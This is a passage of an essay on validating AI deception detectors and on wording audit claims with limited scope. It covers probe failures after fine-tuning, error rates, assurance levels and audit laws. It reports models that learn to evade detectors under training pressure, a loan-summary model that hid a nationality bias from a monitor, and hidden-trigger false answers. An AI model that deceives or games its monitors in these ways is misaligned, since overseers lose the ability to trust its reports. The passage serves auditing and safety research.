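A signal that works in a released model may fail after fine-tuning. Al Zami and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama and Mistral that other researchers had fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender. The detector based on known and unknown answers, rebuilt for each version, had an AUROC of 0.861 in Llama. This was slightly above 0.824, the threshold that one in 40 random directions exceeded. The detector failed in Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.440.

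They also ran the fine-tuned Llama's transcripts through the original Llama and obtained an AUROC of only 0.629. If the original model had scored as well as the fine-tuned one, the text of the conversations could have explained the result. The difference suggests the detector was using something about the fine-tuned model's internal state, though the lies and honest answers also differed in topic.

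Training can also reward a model for getting a low score from the detector. A developer might do this on purpose, by subtracting the detector's score from the reward, or indirectly, by training 20 versions and releasing the one with the fewest flags. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which avoided the penalty and preserved the bias.

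A validation study can test whether training against a detector makes a model lie less or mainly teaches it to avoid detection. This involves training copies of the model to get lower detector scores, then counting their lies with independent labels. Suppose the model told 100 lies before training, of which the detector flagged 73, and 95 lies afterwards, of which the detector flagged 10. Flagged lies fell by 86% but total lies fell by only 5%, so the training mainly taught the model to avoid detection.

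The study should also list the changes that would require a new test, such as new weights, a different threshold or a different kind of question. Small details of the measurement can matter as much. Noël tried 12 versions of one probe that all fit its published description but differed in details such as the layers included and the format of line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, far more than differences between the models did. System prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among the 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

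A detector's results can also depend on whether it uses the model's written reasoning. Al Zami and colleagues compared their main detector with 30 published competition entries. It would have ranked 16th without the activations from the model's reasoning and 7th with them. A developer who turns reasoning off, or a program that drops the reasoning tokens, can therefore change the detector's performance without changing the model's weights.

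### Comparison with medical diagnostic tests

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face similar problems with thresholds, rare conditions and uncertain diagnoses. The STARD guideline lists what they should report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tests that use AI. More than 240 people helped develop the extension, which added or revised 18 items.

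Several entries in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* have close equivalents for confidence signals.

| What a medical study reports | Equivalent for a confidence signal |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | The decision that a flag would support |
| Cut-offs, and whether researchers chose them in advance | The threshold and when researchers set it |
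| Whether the people who made the diagnosis knew the test result | Whether the people who labelled the lies knew the signal's value |
| Other conditions among patients without the disease | Honest mistakes, guesses and role-play among the responses that are not lies |
| Treatment of indeterminate results | Treatment of refusals and unreadable confidence ratings |
| Whether the disease is as common as among the intended patients | Whether lies are as common as in the intended use |
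| Results on an independent dataset, and how it differs | Results on new model families, and how they differ |

A checklist like this would have made some earlier problems easier to spot, such as the mismatch between the Apollo probe's published threshold and its code. But STARD-AI is a standard for reporting, so a study can report every item and still show that a test is poor.

The comparison also has limits. A doctor can often confirm a diagnosis by other means, such as a biopsy, but researchers have no equally direct test of a model's beliefs. A developer can also keep training a model until its score improves, whereas a hospital's preference for a negative result has no effect on the disease.

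### The cost of the standard

One objection is that this would be too much work for any auditor. Testing three sizes in each of nine families would take 27 models. Adding a normally fine-tuned copy of each, and a copy trained against the detector, would bring the total to 81. Many of the originals might be out of date before the testing was finished, and in the meantime auditors would have to do without a signal that might have caught real problems.

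Parts of the study would be relatively cheap. Noël ran ten models with up to 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor with 17 GB of memory. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete counterfactual investigation costs $1 to $2, so 1,000 of them would cost at most about $2,000. Controls such as response length and random directions require little more than reanalyzing existing data. These figures don't cover large models or the verification of beliefs, which remain expensive.

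The evidence required of a detector should depend on the decision it will inform. Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they act on its output in costly ways, such as pausing deployment. A detector that only sets the order in which someone reads transcripts can do much less harm. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, an auditor who reads responses at random finds about one lie per 1,000 responses. If 7% of flags are right, an auditor who reads only flagged responses finds about one per 15. That would save a lot of work, but punishing or deleting a model because of one flag would still be wrong 93% of the time.

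The required evidence might rise as follows:

| Decision | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Which transcripts to read first | The signal finds more problems in this model than random choice or response length does |
| Whether a new version is worse than the last | Error rates in both versions at a frozen threshold, with several prompts |
| Whether to delay a release | A measured false positive rate in this model, and confirmation of the flagged cases by another method |
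| Whether to rule out a hidden behaviour | A measured detection rate on verified cases of that behaviour, including after training against the signal |

Ruling out a behaviour requires the most evidence, because an auditor can investigate a false alarm but has nothing to follow up when the signal misses a case. People may also use a signal approved for a modest purpose to make larger decisions, since the number looks the same in both cases. The study should therefore state which decisions its evidence doesn't support.

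Funding is not the only obstacle to establishing the general claim. To bring the upper bound on the share of model families where the signal fails down to 5%, researchers would need to test 59 independent families without a single failure, and there may not be that many developers who train capable models from scratch. For an important decision about one model, it makes more sense to validate the signal on that model. The auditor would need the developer's help to obtain copies trained to show the behaviour in question and copies given similar but harmless training.

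## How an auditor should word a claim with limited scope

If an auditor reports only that "confidence detects deception", readers don't learn the model, the prompt or the error rate, so they can't tell whether the claim applies to their own case. A scope statement supplies these details. The auditor should put the most important ones in the claim itself, because people often repeat a finding without the rest of the report.

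### The parts of a scope statement

The table lists eight parts and fills them in for one result, Asad and colleagues' use of belief ratings to detect deceptive answers from Qwen3-32B.

| Part | What to state | Entry for the Qwen3-32B result |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release, with its settings | Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning |
| Access | Text, token probabilities or activations | Text only |
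| Audit target | The property, and who or what labelled it | Deceptive answers, as labelled by GPT-5-Nano |
| Prompt and scoring protocol | The test questions, the prompts and the method of reading the score | DeceptionBench scenarios under the Neutral and Persuasive prompts; belief rated on ten steps in the same reply |
| Threshold | The cut-off, and when the auditor chose it | None, since an AUROC covers all thresholds |
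| Error rates | Each rate with its interval | AUROC 0.884, interval about 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Untested conditions | Known failures, and gaps that matter to the reader | Lies compared with honest mistakes; false answers installed by training |
| Expiry | The changes that end the claim's validity | New weights, a new system prompt or a reworded rating question |

Error rates need intervals because a small test can give a good or bad result by chance. An AUROC of A from n₁ positive and n₂ negative cases has an approximate standard error of

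SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂))

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). About 47% of Qwen3-32B's 600 responses were deceptive, so n₁ is roughly 282 and n₂ roughly 318. With A = 0.884, the standard error is 0.014, which gives the interval in the table. The formula treats the responses as independent, but each scenario appears twice, once under each prompt, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. In an actual audit report, the interval that Asad and colleagues calculated by resampling their data would be the better choice.

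For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of 0.60 on the same benchmark came from only 33 deceptive responses. By this formula, its interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71 at its narrowest, so the result doesn't establish that the signal does better than guessing in that model.

### "Confidence detects deception"

With the most important parts included, the claim becomes:

> In Qwen3-32B, low stated belief distinguished deceptive answers to DeceptionBench scenarios from other answers with an AUROC of 0.88 (95% interval about 0.86 to 0.91). The model answered under two system prompts that did not ask for falsehoods, and GPT-5-Nano labelled which answers were deceptive. In Qwen2.5-72B, the signal performed at chance on false answers that training had tied to women's names. The study did not test such answers in Qwen3-32B.

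The failure occurred in a different model, so it doesn't contradict the AUROC. It still belongs in the claim, because a reader worried about hidden triggers might otherwise take a high belief rating as a sign of honesty. Gemma-3-27B, like Qwen2.5-72B, rated such answers highly, with an average belief of 0.84 in the false answers that a woman's name triggered.

### "No sign of hidden behaviour was found"

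A report that an audit found nothing could mean that the model doesn't have the problem or that the test was too weak to detect it. One of the sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* is more specific. It states that a three-week evaluation through an API, the interface that outside programs use, found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This tells a reader the duration, the access and the ability tested, but not how often such an evaluation would find the ability in a model that has it.

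To estimate that, the auditor needs models in which the behaviour is present. Suppose the auditor trained 20 copies of the model to hide one of four behaviours, and another 20 on harmless material. The finding could then read:

> The test did not flag this model. It flagged 14 of 20 copies of the model trained to hide one of four specified behaviours (70%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 88%) and 1 of 20 copies given harmless training (5%, interval 0.1% to 25%). The auditor did not try the test on other behaviours or on copies trained to evade it.

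The reader now knows that the test would miss about three in ten such models, and perhaps more than half. The intervals assume the copies are independent. If the same training recipe produced all of them, the true detection rate for a behaviour that arose another way could lie well outside the interval.

Without such copies, the auditor can report only that the test flagged nothing and that its detection rate is unknown. The auditor would have no evidence for a stronger claim.

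The auditor should also list anything the developer withheld in the scope statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cites precedents in financial auditing. If a developer provided text but refused access to activations, "no sign was found" would partly reflect that refusal.

### "Validated across scales"

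This phrase doesn't identify the scales or the model families, and it can hide failures. Carmichael's probe for errors that confidence misses is a useful example, because its results differ so much between families. For four of them, the claim could be replaced by this list:

| Family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Observability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four sizes, from 124 million | 0.29 to 0.30 |
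| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 to 32 billion | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Pythia | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 0.10 to 0.38, with about 0.10 at 410 million and 1.4 billion |
| Llama | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 0.29, 0.09 and 0.09 |

"Validated across scales" would be a fair summary for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 but wrong for Llama. The claim should also state that the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Otherwise, a reader might assume the result covers the largest commercial models.

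### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have conventions for telling readers how much checking supports a conclusion. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on information other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for instance that a company's reported emissions are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. The practitioner must also summarise the work done and state in the report that the level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

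An audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance. Many sustainability reports receive only limited assurance.

"No sign of hidden behaviour was found" resembles a limited-assurance conclusion, and an auditor of a language model could borrow the warning that such a conclusion requires. That wouldn't provide a detection rate, though, because ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level of assurance. Accountants also know from long experience which checks find which kinds of misstatement, but auditors of language models have little comparable experience with hidden behaviour, so they need to report measured detection rates where they can.

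*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts the idea to AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical duration and access | What an audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, including written reasoning and logits | Abilities that need sophisticated prompting, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to internals, training logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled systems, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
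| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods or cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about yet |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

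The assurance levels affect which signals an auditor can use. Token confidence and P(True) are possible at AAL-1, while activation probes need access to model internals, which starts at AAL-2. But a level describes the depth of an audit, not the accuracy of its detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe, which had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on models trained to lie, would be no more accurate in an AAL-3 audit. A reader therefore needs an assurance level for the whole audit and a scope statement for each signal.

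Auditors must also avoid what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls abstraction errors, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. For example, a company may run research models and customised versions alongside its main product, so a good result for the product may be weak evidence about the others. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in model outputs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed.

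### Certificates that lapse

A finding can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same. A company may change the system prompt, filters, tools or the rules that route requests between models, and any of these changes could shift a confidence score.

*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes live certificates that lose their status when an assumption behind them fails. A certificate would name the model version, the safety configuration, how users access the model, and the changes that would trigger a review. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors reviewed it again. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as company governance, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track the model's behaviour continuously. Rules in aviation and information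 security already work similarly.

The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on this for AI. For a confidence signal, the auditor could define a numerical trigger in advance. Suppose a detector flagged 1% of honest answers during validation. On a fixed set of 5,000 questions that the model answers honestly, it should flag about 50 answers, with a standard deviation of

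√(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 7

The certificate could lapse if a later run flagged more than 71 or fewer than 29, limits that are each three standard deviations from the expected number. The lower limit is included because an unusually low count can be a sign that scores have dropped overall, in which case the detector is probably missing more lies.

This check is easy enough to run after every update, but it covers only honest answers. An update might change how a model lies without changing its honest answers. The auditor would have to repeat the test on known lies to detect that, so the certificate should also have an expiry date.

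### Graded evidence for interpretability

Some audit claims depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs shared standards for checking such claims. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

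One proposed system would grade, for example, the claim that a circuit is minimal. A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly performs a task, and it is minimal if removing any one component makes it worse at the task. The system would measure the drop in performance after each removal, combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, and convert the score into a grade from A to E using cut-offs such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60.

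Lan and colleagues also built a checklist tool that uses a language model to mark ten items as present or missing in a written explanation. In a demonstration, an explanation passed eight items, including evidence from interventions and a comparison with a null baseline. It failed the other two because it didn't show whether the same circuit would appear with different random seeds or after different choices between equally good components.

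The checklist is more useful to an auditor's reader than the grade because it shows what is missing. A grade of B could mean moderate evidence on every point or excellent evidence with one serious gap. But the tool only checks whether an explanation contains evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. It would probably not have caught the mismatch between the Apollo probe's code and its written description.

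Lan and colleagues also propose recording which assumptions and results each claim depends on, which might have limited the damage from that error. If an assumption or result turned out to be false, the system would mark the dependent claims as dubious and alert the people who follow them. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the probe's published detection rate, the system would have warned the people following every audit that cited it.

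Lan and colleagues offer all this as a starting point for debate, and they want people to verify any automatic score. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. In their imagined audit of a medical model, the experiment was reproducible and mostly well designed, but its central claim failed because the experiment measured the probability of the answer "urgent" instead of the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent". Some components that seemed important by the first measure had little or no effect by the second.

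### Audit laws in Illinois, California and the European Union

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent audits from January 1, 2028. The audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law.

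The auditor's report must cover compliance, material deviations, internal controls and the method of the audit. The law doesn't require error rates, intervals, thresholds or an expiry date for any technical measurement. It refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. If they are right, auditors will have few accepted practices to follow when they report a confidence signal.

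A compliance audit also may not establish whether a detector works. Suppose a company's framework commits it to screening new models for sandbagging with an activation probe. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the probe and acted on the results, even if the probe misses most sandbagging. The probe's detection rate would fit naturally in the auditor's description of the method, but the law doesn't require the auditor to include it.

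The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, which may discourage exaggerated claims. A developer might violate this rule by claiming that a detector rules out deception while knowing that it fails on trained lies, if the claim concerned such a risk. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It applies to developers, so it doesn't directly set a standard for auditors' wording.

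California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early draft, describes minimum standards for AI audits under state law. A later CalMatters digest, also written before the bill became law, adds that a state agency could investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The registry standards CIO Dive describes cover auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, but not how they report a measurement.

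The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating technical evidence. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Their technical documentation must include the evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. These requirements cover several parts of a scope statement, but the Act doesn't specify how to report uncertainty in a confidence signal or when a result expires. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Lan and colleagues note that, according to the accompanying guidance, the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency is required.

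Under the Illinois and EU rules, an auditor can include a full scope statement but doesn't have to. For now, how auditors word a claim about a confidence signal depends mainly on their own practice and on what their clients and regulators request.

### Short findings and skipped caveats

Officials need findings they can read quickly, but a complete scope statement may take a page. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would receive a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm is fair.

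Illinois law requires a developer to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. It doesn't require the auditor to approve the summary, so the developer could reduce a careful finding to "the audit found no hidden behaviour". Readers could check the redacted report, but many probably won't.

Research on other subjects suggests that readers can still trust a finding that comes with numerical caveats. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) examines how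 readers in 24 countries understood phrases such as "very likely" in reports on climate change. Readers took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning.

Neither study tested officials who read AI audits, and neither shows whether people remember a caveat when they make a decision. A confident finding without qualifications might still persuade more readers than an accurate one with them. Asad and colleagues' annotators usually found deceptive answers with higher commitment more influential, and in a separate evaluation, answers with higher commitment also sounded more confident to readers. However, these answers differed in other ways too, and they came from models rather than auditors.

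A caveat is harder to skip when it is part of the finding. An auditor who used the Apollo probe could write:

> The detector caught about 73% of lies in a role-playing test and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers. On 13 models trained to lie, it performed close to chance, so a model may be lying even if the detector flags nothing.

At about 40 words, this wording is short enough to copy whole into a summary, and the prompts, scoring rules and intervals can go in the full report. The caveat should depend on the decision the reader is making. A reader deciding whether to trust a model needs the warning about clean results, while one deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know what share of flags are right. That share would be only about 7% if one response in 1,000 were a lie.
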